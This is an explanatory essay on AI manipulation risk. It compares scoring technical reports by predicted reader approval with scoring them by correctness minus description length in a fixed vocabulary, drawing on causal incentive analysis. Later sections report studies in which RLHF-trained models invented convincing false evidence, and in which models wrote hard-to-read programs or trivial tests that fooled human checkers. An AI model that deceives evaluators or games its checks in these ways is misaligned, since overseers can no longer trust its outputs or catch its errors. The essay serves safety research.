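# Does optimizing against a fixed human-authored vocabulary avoid manipulation risk?

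## What are the two targets, and why might the choice matter?

Manipulation risk is the possibility that an AI system will influence people through weaknesses in their judgment because doing so raises its score. The risk is easiest to see in chatbots and news feeds, which are scored on users' reactions. It is less obvious in a system that works only on a technical subject, such as mathematics or chemistry, but that system still has to report its results to people, and its designers have to decide how to score the reports. They could reward reports that readers will probably approve of, or reports that are correct and short, with length measured in a vocabulary that people wrote down before the system started work. Whether the second target removes the risk depends partly on incentives and partly on how people read.

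AI safety researchers have studied restricted systems before, mostly under the name "oracle", meaning a system that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) narrows the idea to oracles for a single domain, in that case mathematics, and treats robust ones as an important step toward safe oracles in general.

### A reactor and its engineers

A system might search for operating rules for a chemical reactor. Each rule is a formula that takes instrument readings, such as temperature or the concentration of a reactant, and returns a setting, such as a coolant flow. The system writes a report containing a rule, and engineers read the report and decide whether to run the reactor that way. The system does not operate any of the plant's equipment directly.

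Chemical engineers already build modest versions of this. In *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, Mitrai (2025) started with a standard stirred-tank controller that solves a new optimization problem at every time step instead of applying a general rule. Mitrai computed the controller's answers for 50 starting concentrations, then searched for a decision tree that reproduced them, with a formula at the end of each branch. The formulas could use only 19 functions listed in advance: a constant, powers of the concentration, exponentials, and products of these. The search took 3.4 seconds and minimized a score that included no engineer's opinion, only a weighted sum of the prediction error, the number of branching points and the size of the coefficients.

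The error term there is a domain check, meaning it tests whether an output is correct in its subject without involving a reader. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) uses a more complete domain check. A neural network simulates the reactor, and each candidate rule controls the simulation for ten time steps from each of 100 starting states. The rule is penalized for the squared difference between the predicted and desired temperatures.

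### Scoring by reader, scoring by length

The target is the score that the system's training or search maximizes. One possible target comes from a learned reader model, a predictor trained on human reactions that scores an output by how it expects readers to respond. The most familiar kind is the reward model, which *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes as a neural network that stands in for human preferences and turns a text into a single number. People compare pairs of texts, and the network learns to give the preferred text the higher number. For the reactor, designers could collect engineers' verdicts on a few thousand reports, fit a predictor to them, and have the system search for the report $y$ with the highest predicted approval:

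$$T_{\text{reader}}(y) = \hat{P}(\text{engineer approves} \mid y)$$

Here $y$ is the whole report, including any words around the rule.

Reader models can predict things other than approval. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built a simulated reader that predicts how much a person will learn from a science article. They calibrated it on 30 undergraduates who answered questions before and after reading, then used it to rank and filter articles. In a second study, people learned more from the articles it selected. This score is less open to manipulation than approval, since a reader who comes away with a false belief gets the question wrong. But it still depends on a model of a reader, and that model took some work to get right. A language model simply told to answer like a student was far too accurate and never said "I do not know".

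Models of approval have their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to isolate surface features such as verbosity, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the tests. Optimizing hard against such a model will therefore find both quirks that real readers do not share and weaknesses that they do. The quirks are a nuisance, but manipulation comes from the shared weaknesses, and there is some reason to think that training picks up more than quirks. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small language model trained to persuade one model reader also became more persuasive to two others that were not used in its training. All three readers were language models, though, so the result alone is weak evidence about engineers.

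The other target uses a fixed vocabulary: a finite set of primitives (words, operations or concepts) that people write before optimization begins and leave alone while it runs. The score is the result of the domain check minus a charge for length:

$$T_{\text{fixed}}(y) = C(y) - \lambda\, L_V(y)$$

$C(y)$ is the domain check, $L_V(y)$ is the description length of the report (the number of bits needed to write it in vocabulary $V$), and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy one bit is worth.

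The bit count is simple if every primitive is equally likely. Suppose the engineers allow 64 primitives, among them "temperature", "plus", "if" and "greater than". Since $64 = 2^6$, picking one primitive takes six yes-or-no choices, or 6 bits. A rule of 12 symbols therefore takes $12 \times 6 = 72$ bits. In general, a rule of $k$ symbols from $n$ primitives takes $k \log_2 n$ bits. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, uses the same count with natural logarithms to rank formulas in astrophysics. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of methods that search for formulas, repeats it.

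Suppose $C$ is minus the average distance, in degrees, between the reactor's temperature and the desired one, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 degrees per bit. A 20-symbol rule takes 120 bits, 48 more than the 12-symbol rule, so it scores higher only if it keeps the temperature, on average, more than 0.48 degrees closer to the desired one.

Numerical constants take extra bits, and how many depends on the precision. A threshold of 350 degrees recorded to the nearest half degree is one of 700 steps, so it takes about 9.5 bits, plus one for the sign. Giving every operator a code of the same length is also a simplification. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), which introduced the count that Desmond uses, acknowledges that a more efficient code would give shorter codes to simpler or more common operators.

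More important, the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. Desmond's example is the tangent function. If the vocabulary includes it, $\tan(x)$ takes two symbols, or 12 bits at 6 bits per symbol. If the vocabulary has only sine, cosine and division, the same function takes five symbols, or 30 bits. So whoever chooses the vocabulary decides which ideas have short descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a related point about ordinary language in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that machines form concepts that people have no words for, and that describing such a concept at length each time is clumsy, even where it is possible. They would add new words as needed. A fixed vocabulary rules that out, and a system working under $T_{\text{fixed}}$ will tend to pass over a good rule whose central idea has no short name.

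### The medium and the target

A fixed vocabulary can serve two purposes, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. It can limit what the system may say, which restricts the medium, or it can provide the measure for scoring what the system says, which makes it part of the target.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs that show how different these targets are. The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short approved list. In one example, the list contains company names, and the oracle's reward increases with the chosen stock's performance over the next week. People read the answer before the week ends, so if investors buy the stock because the oracle named it, their purchases help make the answer correct and increase the oracle's reward. The score still depends on how readers respond, even though the medium is about as narrow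 as a medium can be.

Their counterfactual oracle, by contrast, can give answers of any length. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against the actual outcome. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The reward is $R = I_E\, S(F, o)$, where $S$ measures how close the answer $o$ came to the true value $F$, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise. Since the oracle is rewarded only for answers nobody read, it gets no reward for swaying a reader.

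The same two designs are available for the reactor. Engineers could require reports written in the 64 primitives and let the system pick the permitted rule with the highest predicted approval. The system then couldn't add a flattering paragraph, but it could still choose a rule that looks familiar over one that works better. Alternatively, they could score the rule by $T_{\text{fixed}}$ and let the system attach free-form commentary that nobody scores. The target would then give the system no incentive to make the commentary either persuasive or true.

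A 72-bit rule is not a narrow channel either. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous, and they use 5 bits as an illustration, which allows 32 different messages. Twelve symbols from a list of 64 allow about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ strings, most of them meaningless. If the vocabulary protects engineers, the protection must come from what its words are about or from how the target uses it.

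### Manipulating and misleading

Philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists everyday tactics that plausibly count, such as nagging, guilt trips, and making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper argues that this account fails. Definitions of this sort are also hard to apply to a search procedure, because it is unclear whether a search procedure takes anything to be a norm.

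*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts notions of manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behavior, in this sense, if the behavior increases the reward it gets in training. Anyone who knows how the training works can look for such an incentive without settling whether the system intends anything. For the reactor system, manipulation can then mean influence on a reader's beliefs or choices that works through weaknesses in judgment rather than good reasons, and that the system's optimization favors because it works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and leaves people free to weigh them. A report that persuades engineers with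 sound evidence therefore does not manipulate them, even if the system learned to supply evidence because evidence wins approval.

A misleading output is one that leads readers to accept something false, whether or not anything was optimized for that effect. Suppose the domain check covers concentrations from 0.1 to 0.9, and the winning rule fails above 0.9. The report omits the range because stating it takes extra bits, so engineers wrongly assume that the rule holds everywhere. The omission misleads them, but the search did not favor it for its effect on their beliefs. A system is manipulative if it has learned from thousands of verdicts that engineers approve more often when a report sounds sure of its safety margins, and therefore writes reports that sound sure whatever the margins are. This is still manipulation when the rule happens to be fine and nobody ends up with a false belief.

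The damage to the plant may be the same either way, but the effect of more optimization differs. If fooling engineers raises the score, a stronger search will get better at fooling them. If it does not, a stronger search may still produce misleading reports, but it will not be rewarded for making them more convincing.

In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. So counting suspicious phrases in a report would be a poor way to tell whether it manipulates readers.

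### Goodhart's law

The engineers want a rule that runs the reactor well and that they correctly understand. Both targets, predicted approval and $C - \lambda L_V$, are imperfect stand-ins for this. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it strongly. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. An example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), picking basketball players by height alone, can be extended to cover the main ones.

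Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is usually a good player but rarely the best. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal, so selecting for high $M$ selects for both high $G$ and lucky noise. If $G$ and the noise follow the same bell curve centered on zero, a candidate who scores 4 on the measure has an expected true value of 2. Selecting harder still raises the expected true value, but by less than it raises the measure.

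In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Many extraordinarily tall people have medical conditions that keep them from playing basketball. In the reactor example, a rule would do very well in the simulation because it drives the reactor into conditions that the simulation gets wrong.

Adversarial Goodhart needs another agent with aims of its own, such as a candidate who hears about the height rule and turns up in thick-soled shoes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to learned reward models, where it would mean a system that actively works on the model scoring it. The models in that study were too weak to do this, by the paper's own account, but it expected stronger ones might. (Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal form, in which acting on the measure breaks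 its link with the goal.)

How much harm optimization does depends on the size of the rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, $M = G + \text{error}$. With bell-curve errors, the effect is weak. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers. Persuasive but unsound reports are a plausible source of such errors under $T_{\text{reader}}$, since there is no obvious limit to how much better a report can look than it is. A badly flawed simulation could also produce them under $T_{\text{fixed}}$.

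### The hopeful claim

The argument for the fixed target is that optimization favors a feature of a report only if the feature raises the score or comes along with one that does. Under $T_{\text{reader}}$, anything that moves engineers toward approval raises the score, whether it is a sound argument or a soothing tone. Under $T_{\text{fixed}}$, the score depends on a simulated reactor and a count of symbols, so an engineer's confidence has no effect on it and the search has no reader to exploit. Goodhart's law still applies, and a strong enough search will still go wrong, but its errors should be unrelated to the weak points of human judgment. The result should be reports that people cannot use and will reject.

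Mitrai's tree contains a small specimen. At high concentrations the controller's answer is simply a constant flow of 75 liters per minute. The tree's formula for that region is

$$71.983 + 1.088\,e^{x} - 0.407\,x^2 e^{x} + 0.421\,x e^{1/x}$$

which comes to 75, within a few thousandths, for concentrations between 0.7 and 0.9. Mitrai puts the odd form down to ties between equally good solutions and to the weights in the score. The arithmetic bears out the part about weights: the sizes of the four coefficients add up to about 73.9, so a score that penalizes large coefficients can prefer this expression to the number 75. An engineer who met it would be baffled for a while, and would probably ask for something better. It is hard to see how it could flatter anyone.

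The closest published argument to the hopeful claim is in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which urges more work on AI systems that don't model people. But it also warns that when engineers repeatedly reject strange reports and repair the system, they select for a system whose reports get past them. According to the essay, this outer-loop selection probably exerts much less pressure than a target that includes the reader, but not zero.

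The claim also combines two separate points, that the search gains nothing by fooling engineers and that its failures will look like failures to them. The second is a prediction about engineers, and it does not follow from the first, which is only about what the score depends on. A rule can be wrong for reasons unrelated to its readers and still look right to them.

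## Does either target give the system a reason to influence its readers?

The first half of the hopeful claim is that the search gains nothing by fooling engineers. Researchers have a formal test for this, and a fixed vocabulary passes it. A learned reader model also passes if its designers freeze it before the search begins. But the search can pick very different reports depending on which of the two targets it uses, so the test must leave out something that matters.

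### Drawing the problem

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. The arrows never form a loop. A rectangle marks the decision, and a diamond marks the utility, which is what the decision-maker is trying to maximize. An arrow into the decision represents information the decision-maker has when choosing.

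Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, use the example of a Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He wants green grass, which depends on both the sprinkler and the weather. He can use the sprinkler to make the grass greener. He would also be glad to control the weather, but he can't, because the sprinkler has no effect on it.

For the reactor, the decision is the report and the utility is the score. Whatever the target, an arrow runs from the report to the engineers' beliefs because the engineers read the report. The designers can choose whether a path leads from those beliefs to the score.

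### Three reports and a definition

Suppose the search has narrowed to three reports. Each contains a rule that keeps the simulated reactor an average of 1 degree from the desired temperature at concentrations from 0.1 to 0.9, the range the domain check covers. All three rules fail above 0.9, which the check doesn't test.

| Report | Contents | Length | Predicted approval | Fixed-vocabulary score |
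|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rule in ten familiar symbols | 60 bits | 0.70 | −1.60 |
| B | The same rule, plus the word "safe" | 66 bits | 0.85 | −1.66 |
| C | A rule in four symbols and two unexplained constants | 45 bits | 0.20 | −1.45 |

The lengths follow from the earlier count of 6 bits per primitive and about 10.5 bits per numerical constant, assuming that "safe" is one of the 64 primitives. The fixed-vocabulary score is the negative of the average error (1 degree), minus 0.01 per bit.

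Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a definition that settles whether a system has a reason to influence a variable such as an engineer's confidence. They call the property an instrumental control incentive, and it holds when the system can change its score by way of its effect on that variable. One way to picture it is to split the decision into two copies. One copy acts on the world only through the variable $X$, and the other acts through every other route. If changing the copy that works through $X$ would change the score, there is an incentive on $X$. Formally, every optimal policy $\pi^*$ has to satisfy

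$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

A policy is a rule for choosing, and an optimal policy has the highest expected utility. $U$ is the utility, and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is the information available at the time of the decision. $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have taken if the system had chosen $d$ instead. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took that value while everything else still followed from the actual decision. The inequality needs to hold for at least one alternative $d$, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes explicit in its restatement.

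For the three reports, suppose the score is a live rating, meaning the share of engineers who approve after reading the report. Assume for now that the predicted approvals are exactly right and that approval depends only on how confident the report leaves the engineers. Report B is the best choice, with a score of 0.85. If the engineers received B but had the confidence that A would have left them with, approval would drop to 0.70. Because changing their confidence changes the score, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the engineers' confidence.

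The diagram alone, without any numbers, shows where such incentives are possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't change the variable or the variable can't change the utility, so giving the variable the value it would have had under another decision doesn't change the utility. For any diagram with such a path, they build an example in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. The best decision is 1, and giving the variable the value it would have had under 0 lowers the utility to 0. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but the presence of a path shows only that the incentive is possible.

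Requiring that the decision can affect the variable improved on earlier work. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) studied whether a question-answering system would try to influence the world with its answers, using a broader concept, the intervention incentive, which covers anything the system would benefit from controlling. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that this concept also covers things the system can't bring about. A chess program would benefit if the other player resigned at once, so the concept applies to that resignation whether or not any move could cause it.

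### Live ratings, frozen predictions and counted symbols

Live ratings give the system a reason to influence its readers. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues find this incentive in ordinary training from human feedback. People have to see a system's behavior before they can rate it, so the behavior can influence them and change the rating. The incentive exists even if the system deals with each rater only once. Giving the raters an AI assistant that points out errors and warns of manipulation may well make them harder to fool, but the system's behavior can still change the rating by influencing them, and the system gains an incentive to deceive the assistant as well.

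With a frozen reader model, the score is the approval the model predicts from the report's text alone. The report still changes what engineers believe, but those beliefs don't affect the score. If B left engineers only as confident as A would have, the model would still predict 0.85 for B, because the text would be the same. Engineers did affect the score earlier, when their verdicts were used to train the model, but they gave those verdicts before the system wrote anything, so the report can't influence those verdicts.

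Everitt and colleagues propose this design as a fix. In their example, a system recommends posts to a user to get as many clicks as possible. It has an incentive to shift the user's opinions, perhaps by stirring up emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system still has an incentive to offer posts that people want, but changing anyone's opinions no longer raises its reward.

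Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a stricter version of the repair, in which the score is the number of clicks the user would have given after seeing posts that changed nobody's preferences. Designers cannot observe this number directly in any experiment, because real users click according to the opinions they actually have. Designers must instead infer it, which requires further assumptions about how opinions change over time.

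Like a frozen reader model, a fixed vocabulary gives the system no reason to influence its readers, because neither the domain check nor the bit count depends on a reader. The people who wrote the 64 primitives influenced the score, but like the engineers who trained the reader model, they did so before the report existed. Of the three targets, only live ratings let the report affect the score by changing the real reader's beliefs.

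### Why a frozen reader model is still different

On the numbers in the table, a frozen reader model selects B and a fixed vocabulary selects C.

To see how a search would arrive at B, suppose it tries adding each of the 64 primitives to the end of A. Under predicted approval, it keeps whichever word raises the prediction most. A reassuring word has a good chance of being kept, because the model learned from engineers whom such words had swayed. Under the fixed target, every added word adds 6 bits, which lowers the score by 0.06. None makes the simulated reactor run any better, so the search drops them all.

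The fixed target rejects B only because of its length, so it would also drop a true warning about concentrations above 0.9.

C is not a good rule either, because it fails above 0.9, as B does. But if the predictions are right, 4 in 20 engineers would approve C, compared with 17 in 20 for B, so C is much less likely to reach the plant. That advantage depends on C being opaque. If the shortest rule had also looked familiar, both targets might have chosen it.

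Freezing the reader model changes less than the diagram implies. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, and predicted approval is designed to be a proxy for real approval. If the predictions were perfect, a system maximizing them would choose the same report as one maximizing live ratings, at least in a single round. The test would still find an incentive to influence readers only under live ratings. A more accurate frozen model brings the system's choices closer to those it would make under live ratings.

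Value of information, another concept from the same framework, comes closer to capturing the difference between the targets. A variable has value of information if observing it before deciding would let the decision-maker do better. For Mr Jones, the forecast has this value and the arrival of the newspaper does not. Facts about what reassures engineers have it for a system that must score well with a reader model it can't see inside, because the model learned from those engineers. The same facts have little or no value for a system that already has the list of primitives and the simulator.

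Whether choosing B counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Ward and colleagues define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert, so a system that isn't trying to influence anybody can't manipulate. *The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses a formal account of intention, under which an agent intends to influence a variable if it would be willing to act differently once that effect was guaranteed to happen anyway. A system with a frozen reader model doesn't meet this condition because the engineers' beliefs don't affect its score, so a guarantee about those beliefs gives it no reason to choose differently.

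That seems too lenient. The word "safe" swayed earlier engineers, so it raises the predicted approval, and the search keeps it for that reason. If manipulation is influence that optimization favors because it works on weaknesses in judgment, B qualifies, even though the people now reading the word are not the engineers it first swayed.

### Side effects

The definition deliberately leaves out side effects. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way without any incentive on it, as long as the variable doesn't lead to the utility. Engineers' bafflement at C is a side effect in this sense, and so is their reassurance at B if the score comes from a frozen model.

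Carey defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers a system's influence on a variable whether that influence helps raise the utility or is only a by-product. By that description, it could apply under both frozen targets, since any report changes what its readers believe. Neither design has a control incentive and both could have an impact incentive, so neither concept distinguishes B from C.

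A side effect matters more when the people it affects are easily harmed by accident. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world stable if unintended influence is unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens at once when pressed in the right places but stays shut if somebody fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive to influence people makes a system safe only if the people are stable in this sense.

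They tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumed that users grow more interested in the topics they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender tends to show a user the same topic repeatedly, which shifted preferences even without an incentive to shift them.

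An engineer given an opaque 45-bit rule may be fairly stable, because they can refuse to run a rule they don't understand. It is harder to assume that engineers are stable when the reports they read come from a search against a reader model. That search uses a record of where earlier readers gave way, so random trial and error is a poor model of it.

### Cutting only some of the paths

A frozen model of preferences is a special case of a more general method. A path-specific objective scores an action only for the effects that travel by approved routes. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. To score an action $a$, the designers set the delicate part $Z$ to the value it would have had under some baseline action $\bar{a}$:

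$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the path, and the agent can get through only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, designers score the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The agent responds to changes in the delicate part of the world, here the person's position, but gains nothing by causing them.

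Freezing a preference model amounts to holding $Z$ at its starting value. Designers could instead predict how people would normally change, or simulate how people would respond to a policy the designers trust. These alternatives are more flexible, but they need a good causal model, because experiments alone can't isolate the effect along a single causal path beyond one time step.

This helps with a recommender. A post can get a click because it suits the user's existing tastes or because earlier posts have changed those tastes, so designers can keep the first effect and remove the second. A technical report's effects can't be separated as cleanly, because the report affects an engineer's verdict mainly through what the engineer comes to believe, and its purpose is to inform the engineer. If designers hold all the engineer's beliefs fixed, they have almost nothing left to score. They could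 hold fixed something narrower, such as the engineer's general trust in the system, and let beliefs about the rule vary, but the word "safe" could still influence the verdict through those beliefs.

Penalizing the system for changing its readers creates a different problem. Ward and colleagues observe that a recommender under such a penalty gains by preventing users from developing new interests. Similarly, a reactor system would gain by not teaching the engineers anything.

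### What the diagram can't settle

The graphical test shows only whether an incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't compare the strength of different incentives, and for live ratings the strength makes a large practical difference. An engineer who glances at a single formula and one who discusses the plant with a chatbot every day for a year both complete the path from the decision to the score, so the test gives the same result for both, although the chatbot has far more opportunity to find out what works.

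The test also assumes that the diagram is right. The arrows often follow directly from how designers built the system, but designers can easily miss one. Suppose the engineers read drafts while the search is running, and order extra simulations whenever a draft worries them. The domain check now depends on what they believe, so a reassuring draft faces fewer tests. The target is still written as $C - \lambda L_V$, but a draft can now affect it through the engineers' beliefs. A diagram without an arrow from those beliefs to the domain check would wrongly clear the target.

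### Retraining the reader model

The criterion covers one decision, but real systems write many reports. After a few months, the engineers will probably want to update the reader model with their verdicts on recent reports. Once they do, there is a path from this month's report to next month's score, because the report affects the engineers' beliefs and therefore the verdicts used to retrain the model.

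Suppose a fourth report, D, has a predicted approval of 0.80, compared with 0.85 for B. Reading D leaves engineers more inclined to trust anything marked "safe", so the retrained model predicts 0.95 for next month's best report. If the system issues B instead, next month's best report scores 0.85. The two-month total is 1.75 for D and 1.70 for B. A system trained to maximize the total will choose D, and only because of D's effect on real readers.

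Optimizing each month separately removes that reason. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this principle. The system maximizes only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The paper proves that at each step the system has a control incentive on the current state and reward, but on no later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates control incentives over the whole future. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass, but the new method did not.

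Despite this result, live ratings still give the system a reason to influence the rater, because the overseer's current approval is part of the reward. *MONA* states that the system keeps an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well, and that the method can't stop a chatbot from flattering a user in a single reply. The paper also reports that when approval depends on what happened after an action, a system can again learn harmful multi-step plans, even though it is trained to optimize only one step ahead.

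A reader model that designers keep retraining is open to a similar problem. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes it in actor-critic training, where one part of a system, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor is trained only to get a good score from the critic, so by the single-decision criterion it has no incentive to control the world. But the critic is also learning to predict the real reward, and the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world to get more of that reward. A reader model that designers keep fitting to live verdicts is in the critic's position, and the engineers' reactions are the reward.

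Retraining can also make earlier influence permanent. If B-style reports have been going out for months, the new verdicts come from engineers who have grown used to them, and retraining fits the model to that habit as if it were a preference. Everitt and colleagues caution that a click predictor has to predict what the original user would click, excluding the effect of earlier posts, and they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post. The equivalent for the reactor would be to collect verdicts only from engineers who have never read the system's reports, but a single plant would soon run out of such engineers. A fixed vocabulary needs no new verdicts, so earlier influence can't become permanent this way unless people revise the vocabulary in response to what they have read.

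## What do experiments that vary the target show?

By the formal test, a frozen reader model is as harmless as a fixed vocabulary, so any difference between them must be in what they select. The ideal experiment would train one copy of a system on predicted approval and another on correctness minus description length, optimizing both equally hard. It would then show people the wrong outputs of each and count how many they accept. None of the experiments below makes that comparison, but they do vary parts of the target. One shows that optimizing a fixed score, with no learned model of any person in it, can still produce work that fools people.

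### Rewards learned from readers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's verdicts, then train a system by trial and error to score well on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a language model's mistakes harder to catch. Their main measure was the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that human readers judge correct. They compared each model before and after training on problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in accuracy alone can't explain a change in the rate.

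The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried rewards from two predictors, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Afterwards, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could read the full passage and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

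The other task was programming, where the reward was a fixed score: whether a program passed two simple tests.

| Task and reward | False acceptance rate | Evaluators' overall error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by predicted judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, scored by predicted chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
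| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. On the questions, the models had invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the evidence they invented was more coherent and relevant. One trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

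Both learned rewards were frozen reader models, so the graphical test would find no incentive to influence the evaluators. Yet the false acceptance rate rose by about 24 points in each case. The reactor report with the word "safe" was meant to illustrate this problem, in which weaknesses recorded from earlier readers could also be exploited in new ones.

The question-answering numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage during training, so both scored arguments about a text they had no access to. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, which in roughly 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward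 couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the setup based on chatbot preferences. They switched to a newer model that could take in the whole passage, gave the reward model the passage too, and had the system reason before answering instead of after. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

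In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team defends the setup. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long article, and that training software commonly cuts long inputs. Whichever side is right about realism, the size of the effect shouldn't be taken as typical of RLHF, because the target here could hardly detect wrong answers at all. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study after the repair, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that the repaired model got wrong were easier or harder for people to catch than the original model's errors.

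### A fixed score built from readers' habits

The programming result bears more directly on fixed targets. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed two unit tests and 0 otherwise. Each test ran the program on one input and compared the output with the right answer. The score was fixed before training began, used no trained predictor, and checked the program's actual output. The false acceptance rate still rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

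The explanation is that Wen and colleagues chose the two tests to imitate their human evaluators. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to learn how the evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote their own tests, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two simplest, meaning those that the most programs from the untrained model could pass.

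The two-test rule imitated the evaluators well. Whether a program passed the two tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness, meaning a pass on every test, correlated with the verdicts at 0.49. The rule therefore predicted the verdicts better than correctness did, and was in effect a reader model that people had written by hand.

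Training against the rule removed the faults that simple tests expose and left the others. The evaluators' own tests had played no part in training, but they were also simple and missed the same faults. Evaluators usually caught the untrained model's programs with the first test they wrote. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test they tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

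The programs also became harder to read. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions (short named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions. The evaluators did not reject these programs, although the hopeful claim predicts that people would. When they couldn't follow the logic, they relied on writing tests, and the model had been trained to write programs that pass tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. An unreadable program is therefore more persuasive if it makes readers rely on a check that it passes.

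Only ten evaluators did this task, all students with Python experience. Nine of them made more errors after training, and the result was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

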